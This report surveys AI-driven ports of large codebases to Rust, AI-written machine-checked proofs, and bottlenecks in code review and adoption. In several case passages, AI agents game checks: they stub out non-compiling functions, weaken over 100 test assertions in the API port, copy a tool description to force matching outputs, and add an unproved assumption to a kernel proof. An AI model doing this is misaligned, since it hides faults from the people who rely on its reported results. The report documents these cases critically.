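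Sumner had ruled out a rewrite by hand because he thought it would take three engineers about a year, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. In May 2026, he tried a rewrite with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though at first he didn't expect it to work.

He first spent three hours discussing with the model how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and this discussion became a written guide. Agents then worked out which code owned each data field in the program and how long the field had to last, and recorded the answers in a table. Rust needs these ownership rules, which the Zig code left unstated.

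After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents worked through all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

The first draft took about a day. The hourly log in Sumner's post adds up to about 758,000 new lines by the afternoon of May 4. None of the code worked yet, and the agents spent the next ten days repairing it. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got the basic commands to run, and then started on the tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On May 14, every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the code.

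Several agents shared one copy of the code and undid each other's work with version-control commands. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty ones, much as some of ORBIT's models had left to-do comments. He changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. One new rule required reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

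Sumner estimates that the model's work cost about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig, roughly three to five times what Reboot cost per line of C. At Bun's rate, porting BIND would cost about $213,000 and porting 100 million lines would cost $31 million, which is still small compared with the salaries of the engineers who would otherwise do the work.

The case also supports treating a port as many short tasks. Three engineers working for a year is about 6,000 hours, or 375 times the 16-hour minimum for Claude Mythos Preview. If the port had been one indivisible task, METR's trend would have put it in early 2029, even with a doubling every four months. Line-count formulas seem even less accurate. The formula that gave BIND 138 person-years would give a program of Bun's length more than 100, while Sumner estimated three for the port. But his figure is a guess about work nobody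 did, and he watched over the agents for most of the 11 days.

A faster port also falls less far behind as the original changes. Linux gained about 563,000 lines in one release cycle, slightly more than the whole of Bun. Agents working at the pace of the Bun port could translate that much in 12 days, although kernel code would probably take longer.

### Reviewing a million lines

The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, and he didn't read all of them. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust, and he read a lot of the code himself, with the two versions side by side. By July, Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust. Reading them all at the pace of Danjou's one-person port would take 3 to 6.5 years.

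Most of the evidence came from Bun's test suite. On one Linux system it has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. Some tests put the program under the kind of load that MirrorCode and ProgramBench leave out, for example by using up every network connection the machine allows. Bun's developers wrote the suite in TypeScript, and it runs against the finished program, so the agents didn't have to translate it. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed that the tests were running.

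The reviewing agents also caught faults that the compiler had accepted. In one, the new code called a C library to close a connection to another program. The call returns immediately, but the library still needs the connection's memory until it finishes closing a moment later. Rust freed that memory automatically as soon as the function had moved on, so the C library would have used freed memory and freed it a second time. Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with an address, so this sort of mistake can get past it wherever Rust and C code interact.

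Bun still has many such places. About 4% of its Rust code, or some 27,000 lines, is inside "unsafe" blocks, most of which are single lines that call C or use an address from C++. Bun also relies on C and C++ libraries that the agents did not port, including BoringSSL (Google's version of OpenSSL) and uWebSockets (which handles web connections). These libraries are the parts of Bun that most resemble internet infrastructure.

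Another worry about AI-written code is that the team won't be able to maintain it. Sumner responds that the agents kept the old structure, so anyone who understood a Zig file will understand its Rust counterpart. This is an advantage of a port over a fresh design. ProgramBench's solutions, which have most of their code in one to three files, suggest what can happen without an existing structure to follow. But the ported code is less like normal Rust and contains more unsafe code than a redesign would. Sumner plans to reduce the unsafe code gradually.

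### Faults that Bun's tests missed

By July 8, users and developers had found 19 new faults that came from the port, all of which Sumner says the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In simplified form, one line of the Zig read:

```zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
```

The agents translated it as:

```rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
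```

The line adds a file to a list and checks the result. Zig runs it in every build, but Rust removes it from release builds, so the file was not added and a feature that reloads changed web pages broke for some users. The feature still worked in debug builds, which would have made the fault hard for a developer to reproduce.

A second fault involved text stored as pairs of bytes. When the input had an odd number of bytes, the Zig code ignored the last one, but the Rust function that replaced it crashed the program. In a name server, a fault like that could let anyone crash the server with a single malformed packet.

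In a third case, an agent used a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, and nobody replaced it. That cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The lower limit also exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust stopped the program at that point, whereas the Zig builds for Mac and Linux would have written past the end of the array.

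Nineteen faults is about one per 41,000 lines of Rust, which seems low for a change of this size. But the count covers less than two months, and most of Bun's users were still on the old version. Rare faults would take much longer to appear. Since the merge, the team has run 11 rounds of AI security review and fuzzed Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which has led to about 15 more fixes.

By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release. After 2,000 builds of a test project in one process, it used 609 megabytes of memory, while the old version used 6,745. It was also 2% to 5% faster in his benchmarks, whereas Reboot's ports were mostly slower than the originals. Not all of these gains came from Rust, since the team also improved its tools for finding memory leaks, but they show that an AI-written port needn't be slower than the original.

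Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since June 17, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Simon Willison (2026) reported on his weblog that he had found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, which supports the claim that it uses the Rust version. The database company Prisma tested the new Bun on a memory leak and a connection failure it had run into before, then launched a public beta on it. On July 19, however, Willison noted that the Rust version was still only in Bun's preview channel, without a regular release.

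### Anthropic's Messages API

Bun's agents had a thorough test suite to work against. Anthropic's rewrite of its API better shows what happens when the tests cover less of what users depend on. Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps send requests to Claude through this API. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and fall 2026, and the company wanted code that used less processor time than its Python code did. Python is already memory-safe, so security was not the main reason for the change.

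Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. It passed about 98% of its tests in April. But when engineers compared it with the Python version on live traffic, the two matched on only about a quarter of requests, according to the French technology site menow.fr.

Both figures can be true because one request can depend on many behaviors. If each request depended on 69 behaviors, and the new code got each one right 98% of the time, only about a quarter of requests would match (0.98<sup>69</sup> ≈ 0.25). Alternatively, one small difference, such as a missing field, could affect three-quarters of requests, and fixing it would raise the match rate to almost 100%. A match rate of 25% therefore shows that the port isn't ready, but it doesn't measure how much work remains.

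The tests were part of the problem. Engineers found that the AI had weakened more than 100 assertions, the lines in a test that state the expected result, when it translated the tests from Python. For example, the original assertion might require a reply to have exactly the specified fields and values, while the weakened version only requires that the reply isn't empty. Code with almost any mistake in it can pass the weakened version.

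This is harder to notice than a deleted test, because the number of tests stays the same and they all pass. It's also a risk for C infrastructure. Tests that send queries to a name server over the network could stay as they are, like Bun's, but tests written in C that call the server's internal functions would have to be ported along with the code. One way to check the ported tests would be to deliberately add faults to the program and see whether the tests fail. Another would be to have someone other than the agent that wrote the code compare each assertion with the original.

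Anthropic then compared the two versions on live requests. This was harder than it would be for a name server, because a language model can give two different replies to the same request even when the software has no fault. The engineers therefore ran the model once for each request and fed its recorded output through the new code as well. Any remaining difference had to come from the code that prepares the request or packages the reply. A Russian account of the project, *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust*, adds that the engineers compared the two versions at each stage of processing, and that Anthropic says it did so without reading customers' text.

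In an isolated environment, agents then traced each difference to its cause and proposed a fix. Engineers reviewed every change, and further traffic showed whether the fix had worked. The team also kept the lessons from each review for later agents.

The human review caught at least one fix that would have passed the comparison. The new code lacked the description of a tool, so an agent copied the description into the program's files. This made the outputs match, but presumably only until someone changed the original. An engineer rejected the fix. Agents aiming for a higher match rate may well find more such shortcuts, so a perfect match rate is more convincing if people have also read the fixes that produced it.

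Anthropic moved public traffic to the Rust version in September without interrupting the service. According to Anthropic's own figures, the new version uses about 70% less processor time per request and more than 80% less memory, and the median wait for the first piece of a reply fell by about 20%. The processor figure comes from one region and the waiting time only from Claude Code requests, as menow.fr points out.

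When AWS replaced its authorization engine, live traffic also exposed mismatches that earlier checks had missed. AWS's shadow runs lasted a year, while Anthropic went from a 25% match rate to full use in four to six months. AI probably shortened the work of finding and fixing mismatches, but the two services are too different for a direct comparison.

### GitHub's gradual replacement

GitHub more slowly ported the Copilot runtime, the program that runs its coding agent, to Rust. Stephen Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the port produced 800,000 lines of production Rust and says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The original was in TypeScript, which is memory-safe, so this port too had aims other than memory safety. GitHub (2026) told users in late August that its command-line tool was significantly faster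 because it ran on the Rust version. The tool's terminal interface is still in TypeScript.

The port took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The team replaced the old program piece by piece, using an interface that lets JavaScript call compiled code, and kept shipping releases throughout. Each new piece could therefore run in the real product long before the last one was ready, and new faults were easier to trace to a recent change. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. A kernel may have to be replaced this way, since few operators would accept an entirely new one.

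People reviewed the changes in 128 batches averaging more than 6,000 lines each, while Danjou's batches were a few hundred lines. The reviewers had to review about 240,000 lines a month, 12 to 24 times as many as Danjou did. Either many people shared the reading or they read much less closely than he did, so "human review" can mean very different things in different reports.

The most quoted figures are just as easy to misread. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. The token bill leaves out salaries, and a port that goes through 128 rounds of review while a product keeps shipping takes a lot of staff time. The bill is plausible, at 15 cents per line of Rust compared with 21 cents for Bun.

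### Writing time and checking time

The table sets the three rewrites beside an experiment from February 2026 in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime | Messages API | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript | Python | None (fresh design) |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig, about 780,000 of Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | Core request path | 100,000 lines of Rust |
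| Writing time | 11 days until all tests passed | 14.5 weeks, including checks | About a week for the first version | Two weeks |
| Further checking before use | 34 days to use in Claude Code, over 9 weeks to a regular release | Included above | 4 to 6 months | Not in use |
| Cost of the AI's work | $165,000 | $120,000 | – | Just under $20,000 |
| Human role | One engineer supervised the agents and read some of the code | People reviewed 128 batches of changes | Engineers reviewed every fix | A researcher set up the tests and let the agents run |
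| Present use | Claude Code, since June 2026 | GitHub's command-line tool, by August 2026 | Public traffic, since September 2026 | Experiment |

Anthropic spent 18 to 26 weeks checking and fixing code whose first version took about one week. Bun passed its tests after 11 days but had still not had a regular release 66 days later, so the period after writing was at least six times as long as the writing itself. The ratio is higher if the ten days of repairs before the tests passed don't count as writing, because the first draft took about a day.

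Matt Suiche, who has published ntoskrnl-rs, a kernel similar to the NT kernel behind Windows, also argues that verification is now the bottleneck. The two Anthropic cases support his argument and suggest that how long checking takes depends less on the size of the program than on how much of its behavior the tests already cover. Bun had 1.39 million checks that agents could run at any time, and it was in production use within five weeks. The API's tests covered less of what mattered, and some had become too weak to be useful.

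These ratios give a rough idea of how long a port of BIND might take. At Bun's pace, agents would need about two weeks to produce a version that passed the original tests. Checking it would then take about three months at Bun's ratio of six to one, or eight to twelve months at the API's ratio. The total of roughly three months to a year assumes that a team is ready to start, can see live traffic and can decide for itself when the program is good enough. ISC could have a team ready, but it would need operators' help to see live traffic. It could also decide when to release the new version, but each operator would decide whether to install it.

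More computing power would shorten only part of the checking time. Agents can investigate many mismatches at once, and faster models would finish sooner. But some differences appear only when a particular customer sends an unusual request, and some faults appear only after weeks of running. Checking time is therefore likely to fall more slowly than writing time, and the ratio of checking to writing could rise further even as the whole process gets faster.

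### How far to trust the reports

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and sells Copilot. All three reports are therefore partly advertisements for the tool that did the work, and almost all the figures come from the companies themselves. The people involved also had advantages most maintainers lack. Sumner wrote the original Bun and had early access to an unreleased model.

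However, the companies took real risks on the results. Anthropic now runs its main service on the new code, and it would lose customers if that code had a serious fault. Taking that risk is stronger evidence than a benchmark score. The reports also include embarrassing details, such as the weakened tests and the 25% match rate, that a pure advertisement would have left out.

A bigger problem is that companies rarely publish failed attempts. After three successes in three attempts, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 80% chance that the next one succeeds, but it applies only if every attempt is counted. If nine other companies had tried similar ports and given up without reporting it, the success rate would be 25%. The three cases are therefore good evidence that such a rewrite is possible, but not of how often one works.

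### Rewrites of C infrastructure

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an AI-led rewrite replacing a widely used name server, encryption library, routing daemon, web server or kernel subsystem. The C compiler in the table is probably the closest large project, since compilers are also old, complex programs that most other software depends on.

SoylentNews' *Claude Opus 4.6 spends $20K trying to write a C compiler* relays the account of Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who had 16 agents write the compiler from scratch in Rust, unsupervised. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the compiler could build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three processor families. But it could not build some other projects, and the programs it produced were not very efficient. Carlini said it was "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler". As a former security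 tester, he was also uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never personally verified.

Building Linux is an impressive test, but the compiler was still some way from being an accepted replacement. This may be partly because it was a new design, so the agents had no original code to translate line by line. They also used an older model than the one that ported Bun, and a newer one might do better.

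The lack of an infrastructure rewrite is only weak evidence that AI can't produce one. The Bun port was finished in May 2026 with a model that was not yet public. If a team had started on BIND in June and needed up to a year, it could still have been checking the result in December. Motive may also matter. Anthropic and GitHub each owned the program it rewrote, paid for the work and benefited directly from faster code. BIND's maintainers would have to find the money and persuade operators to share their traffic, for a port whose main benefit would be preventing attacks.

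## Machine-checked proofs written by AI

In 2026, two MIT researchers used AI agents to prove in 102 days that a small Unix-like kernel meets its specification. A similar proof that people finished in 2009 took about 20 person-years. A proof covers every input, including the ones an attacker would choose, and a computer can check it without anyone reading the code. AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing proofs, but someone still has to state exactly what the software should do, which is hard for old programs with many undocumented behaviors. Proofs will therefore probably cover encryption routines and message parsers long before they cover a whole name server or Linux.

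### A small example

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. Suppose a name server must copy a host name of `n` bytes into a buffer with space for `room` bytes, and first works out how many bytes to copy. In Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, that step could look like this:

```lean
def copyLength (n room : Nat) : Nat :=
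  if n ≤ room then n else room

theorem copyLength_fits (n room : Nat) : copyLength n room ≤ room := by
  unfold copyLength
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.le_refl room
```

The first two lines are the program. The line that starts with `theorem` is the specification, which requires that the result never exceed the space available. The last four lines are the proof, which has two cases. If the name fits, the result is `n`, and the program has just tested that `n` is no larger than `room`. Otherwise the result is `room`, which is exactly the space available.

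Lean checks each step and rejects the file if any step fails. This proof covers every possible length, while random tests could try only a small share of them.

But the specification is weak. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy it, even though the server would then never copy anything. A second theorem could require the server to copy in full any name that fits, but neither theorem would specify how to handle names that are too long. This function cuts them short, whereas the safe Rust version of the same copy returned an error. That could be dangerous, since the shortened name might belong to someone else, but Lean would accept the proof whether the function shortened the name or returned an error.

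### What a proof takes on trust

Besides the specification, users have to trust the proof checker. Lean and Rocq, another proof language, reduce each proof to basic steps that a fairly small core program checks. Other tools require users to trust much more code. *APAS-VERUS* (Milnes, 2026) describes using AI to verify 121 textbook algorithms with Verus, a tool for Rust. Verus relies on the automatic solver Z3, which doesn't give it a proof that a second program could check. Slides from the Topos Institute put the code that a Verus user must trust, including Rust and its libraries, at about 2 million lines.

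Most proofs are about source code, so a compiler bug could still produce a faulty program. One remedy is to use a verified compiler such as CompCert, and another is to prove the theorem about the compiled program itself.

The hardware must also behave as the proof assumes. The MIT kernel proof uses a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) compared this model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 differences. Some were harmless, but in one case the model assumed that a disk handles requests in order, and the emulator's disk sometimes didn't. After correcting the model, they had to revise the proofs for the disk driver.

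### The cost when people write the proofs

The usual baseline is seL4, a very small kernel. According to Martin Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), it had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day of work per line of C. At that rate, proving BIND correct would take nearly 1,600 person-years, more than eleven times ISC's estimate for writing it. CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

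Cryptography is the main area where verified code is already in wide use. Firefox has used routines from HACL*, a verified library, since 2017. Chrome's encryption library, BoringSSL, includes arithmetic code from Fiat Cryptography, which generates code together with its proof. These routines are short, mistakes in them are very damaging, and their correct output is already defined mathematically.

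The method is now spreading to Rust. Microsoft has been rewriting SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, in Rust, and slides from Lean (2026) describe how engineers verify that code as written, without restricting it to a subset of the language. Verified code can also be fast. AWS protects private data with random noise from a verified generator, which produces one common type of noise more than twice as fast as a standard library does.

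### What AI provers can do

Language models were poor at writing machine-checked proofs until recently. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that GPT-4 proved only 20% of a set of seL4 theorems, although nearly 40% of them have one-line proofs. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, list eight later or similar systems that proved between 12% and 48% of their test theorems.

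Kan and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 one lemma at a time, with up to 30 attempts per lemma and the checker's error message after each failure. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs, and all 217 lemmas in a safety proof for parts of Rust's standard library that contain unsafe code. Human proofs of these lemmas are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Experts had also already chosen the lemmas, and choosing them is a large part of the work in a new proof.

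In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) found that their prover, which runs on Claude Fable 5, could solve nearly all the problems in two older benchmarks. So they built a harder one, AEGIS, from Rust solutions to programming puzzles. A tool translates each solution into Lean and makes every possible overflow or failed array access explicit, so the prover has to deal with each one.

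*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) sets a broader task, in which agents write both the code and the proofs for projects with several modules.

| Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Prove or refute claims about short programs | 189 of 189 |
| NTP4VC | Prove or refute conditions from industrial verification | 597 of 600 |
| Iris core | Prove lemmas that experts had stated | 4,257 of 4,257 |
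| AEGIS | Prove claims about translated Rust code | 1,054 of 2,000 |
| Vero | Write and prove whole projects | 27 of 43 |

The AEGIS score may understate the prover's skill, because the prover had only 30 minutes per claim and the benchmark's developers also generate false claims, which a prover can refute but not prove. The Vero result is more relevant to infrastructure. GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects, because the remaining specifications often depended on facts about the whole project that the model hadn't worked out.

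In five Vero runs, an agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, less efficient one. The specifications allowed this because they didn't cover speed, but it would be a bad choice for a busy name server. Vero also leaves out concurrent protocols, which are central to most server software.

### A kernel and a set of security protocols

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's kernel, xv6, is a teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It runs on several processor cores and has processes, a file system and device drivers. One of their theorems is that when a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. For this to hold, the kernel has to manage memory, interrupts, the disk and power failures correctly. The theorem is about the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

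The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof, and tools generated another 330,000 lines. The project spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, in addition to the cost of rented machines. At per-token prices it would probably have cost far more, since the agents processed 174 billion tokens of input, nearly all of it repeated text.

The researchers didn't need to read the proofs, but they did much of the design. They wrote 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words. Agents were good at proving a clearly specified function correct and bad at choosing abstractions or planning proofs about concurrency. Several times, an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard its work and set a more precise goal.

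A valid proof could also be worthless. At one point, the theorem about surviving power failures assumed that the machine restarted with a fresh disk each time. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers found out only when they asked whether every part of the project was complete. Another agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it had not recognized.

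The proof was still very useful, because work on it exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. Several of the kernel bugs occurred only when two events happened almost simultaneously, a kind of fault that MirrorCode and ProgramBench can't test for. The proof was also fairly easy to maintain. The agents updated it for 26 new versions of the kernel, typically in 35 minutes each. Evidence from testing has to be gathered again after each change, but agents can repair and recheck a proof within hours.

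*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger body of code with weaker guarantees. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents write and verify encryption routines and several secure communication protocols in SPARK, a form of the Ada language suited to automatic proof. The proofs show that a few of the routines compute the right result, but for the protocols they show only that the code is free of run-time errors such as overflows and reads outside an array.

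| | seL4 | xv6 | SPARK collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 77,700 lines |
| Author of the code | People | People | AI, except one small module |
| Author of the proofs | People | AI | AI and automatic solvers |
| Human time | 20 person-years | Two researchers over 102 days | About 16 hours for three of the modules |
| Main guarantee | Code matches a full specification | Kernel stays consistent; listed commands give the right output | Mostly no run-time errors |

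Philipp estimates that AI cut the human work by a factor of 20 to 40, but the estimate rests on one comparison of six hours of supervision with a junior developer's six weeks. The xv6 project gives a similar figure. If both researchers worked on it full time, it took about 0.56 person-years, or 27 times less work per line than seL4.

At that rate, BIND would take about 58 person-years and Linux about 2,700. A second project could lower these figures by reusing some of the xv6 tools, but larger programs have more parts that affect one another, which could raise them. Checking would also take longer. The xv6 proof takes 81 minutes to build and check on a 24-core machine, so a proof for BIND could take nearly six days. The researchers' newer version in Lean builds about five times faster, so this problem seems solvable.

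### Kleppmann's argument

Kleppmann, who wrote a well-known book on data systems, predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argues that most companies skip proofs because proofs cost them more than the bugs would, especially since users bear much of the cost of bugs. Language models can make proofs cheap, and their tendency to make things up does little harm because the checker rejects any invalid proof. AI also increases the need for proofs by producing more code than people can review.

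The results of 2026 support Kleppmann's claim about cost, but they give less support to his expectation that the process could become fully automatic within a few years, since the xv6 proof needed two experts throughout. He also accepts that the difficulty will move to specifications, but he thinks writing them is far easier than writing proofs by hand. Specifications probably do take far less labor, but once AI can produce proofs easily, mistakes in the specifications become the main risk.

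The prediction site Manifold has a market on his forecast, *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?*, but it is weak evidence. It gave a 17% chance, with only about ten traders betting play money. It resolves Yes only if a language made mainly for proofs enters the top ten of TIOBE, a ranking of programming languages based on web searches. Proofs about Rust code would not count unless they became standard practice in Rust. If agents write most of the proofs, few people may search for Lean, and the market could resolve No even if verified software became common.

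### Why specifications are hard

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. The model fixed 85.0% of the bugs without a formal specification and 95.1% with a correct one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one.

Only 56% of the specifications the AI wrote passed an audit. The true share may be below half, because Ma and colleagues also report that 51% of the specifications for fixed bugs and 92% of those for unfixed bugs failed. The faulty specifications usually covered only part of the required behavior, like the theorem that a function returning 0 satisfies.

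Protocols are hard to specify because a program can meet its specification and still fail to communicate with other programs. In Philipp's project, an agent wrote code for SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins. SSH makes each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof passed because none of the specifications covered the order. The opening exchange with another SSH program seemed to work, but the fault appeared only when the other program sent its first encrypted packet.

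A written standard doesn't always settle what a specification should require. The DNS standard left the order of records unclear, so a specification that followed it faithfully might have allowed the change that broke name lookups for Cloudflare's users.

Ordinary specifications also leave out timing, so a verified encryption routine can still leak its key through how long it takes to run. Philipp tested for such leaks with measurement tools. Researchers can prove that a program's steps don't depend on the key, but they need a different kind of specification, and the processor may still add delays that the proof doesn't cover.

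For a port, the old program could serve as the specification, and an agent could try to prove that the new one always behaves the same way. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that such a proof requires a precise mathematical account of what the old code means. C leaves some operations undefined. The proof would also have to exclude the inputs that trigger the old program's memory faults. A hand-written specification can miss old behavior too, as AWS found when it ran its verified authorization engine on live traffic.

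Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, doubts that every layer of the system will ever have a specification. The xv6 project partly supports this view. Its model covers only three kinds of device and still needed corrections after testing. Linux has drivers for far more devices, including many whose makers have never published a complete description. AI could draft models of such devices from the driver code, but it might copy the driver's mistakes into the model.

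### Which components proofs could cover first

Some useful properties need almost no new specification. "No overflow" and "no access outside the array" mean the same thing in every program, so an agent can start proving them without knowing what a name server does. Such a proof would have caught the fault in Bun's port that crashed the program on text with an odd number of bytes, but not the line that disappeared from release builds, because that omission caused wrong behavior rather than a run-time error.

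| Component | What proofs could cover | What would still need testing |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption routines | The whole calculation | Timing leaks and speed |
| Parsers for DNS records and certificates | No crashes; accepted messages fit the format | Malformed messages that real clients send |
| "Unsafe" sections of Rust code | Memory safety | Calls to C libraries and hardware |
| Name-server and routing logic | Selected rules, such as never using expired records | Undocumented behavior, compatibility and heavy load |
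| Small kernels and hypervisors | Separation between programs | Real devices and speed |
| Linux as a whole | A few subsystems | Most drivers |

Encryption routines come first because verified versions are already in use and AI makes it practical to produce more. Parsers are probably next. Philipp's agents have already proved that their parsers for certificates and web requests follow the written formats. The unsafe sections of a Rust port are also a good target, since they are a small part of the code but contain most of the remaining memory risk. In Bun they total about 27,000 lines, roughly four times the length of xv6, although many call C code that would need its own specification.

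A full proof of BIND or nginx seems much further off and may not be the best use of effort. Comparing a new name server with the old one on live queries can reveal behavior that nobody thought to specify. Such comparisons are harder for kernels, so a proof would add more there. But a kernel proof requires the most time from experts and the most detailed hardware model.

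## Records of review, release and adoption

Past replacements suggest that a port that already passes its tests would need one to four years to become the default in a major Linux distribution, and longer to carry most traffic. Review, compatibility problems, release schedules and operators with no urgent reason to switch all add delay. AI tools have multiplied the amount of code developers write but raised the number of finished releases by only about 30%. AI can shorten some of the delays, and a wave of AI-discovered security holes may give operators a stronger reason to switch.

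### From lines of code to releases

Developers usually save their work in small bundles called commits. When they finish a piece of work, they submit a pull request, asking the project's other developers to review the change and add it to the main code. From time to time, they package the main code as a numbered release for users.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of AI at each of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

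| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for missing human effort. A simplified version with one stage shows how strong the effect is. Let *x* be the amount of code and *h* the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, both equal to 1 before AI, and give them equal weight:

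output = (½*x*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*h*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If *h* stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights give a ceiling. It rises only if people put in more effort or AI takes over some of their work, as it has begun to do with code review.

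The same study found that the number of new apps across four app marketplaces has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the four. That result applies only loosely to infrastructure, because a new app has to find users, whereas a port of BIND would have a known set of possible users who already run a working program.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

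The GitHub data can't show how reviewing changed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's internal records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than the average company's.

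Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise could have other causes. Comparing developers with their own earlier output, and adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, gave a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, though the 18% wasn't statistically significant. Both methods may understate a gain that grows with use.

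Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

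The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer therefore did barely any more careful reading, even though the company badly wanted more output. Its developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterward, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but He and colleagues had no data on security holes or outages.

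AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Most infrastructure code is much older than that, so maintainers of BIND or OpenSSL may gain less from AI in their daily work. But a port starts a new codebase in a newer language, so the same result might favor rewriting old code over patching it. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the study can't separate the effect of technology from that of age.

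### Maintainers' time and policies

A company can order its staff to review more, but open-source maintainers are often volunteers or work on small grants. Useful work once moved slowly through OpenSSL, one such project. In 2015, Joe Birr-Pixton found a bug that let a malformed certificate send OpenSSL into an endless loop. He told the podcast Open Source Security (2025) that someone had already fixed the bug in 2002, but another developer had rewritten the same code on a parallel branch. When the branches were merged, the fix ended up in a section that the compiler ignored, and no test caught the mistake. Birr-Pixton sent OpenSSL a patch and a test. The project fixed the bug but took two years to accept the test. He stresses that OpenSSL is now a completely different project.

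Studies of open-source projects give mixed evidence on how closely people check AI-written contributions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories of AI software. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was below 30%, but their work was already reviewed less often than others' before agents came into use, at a rate of about 50%.

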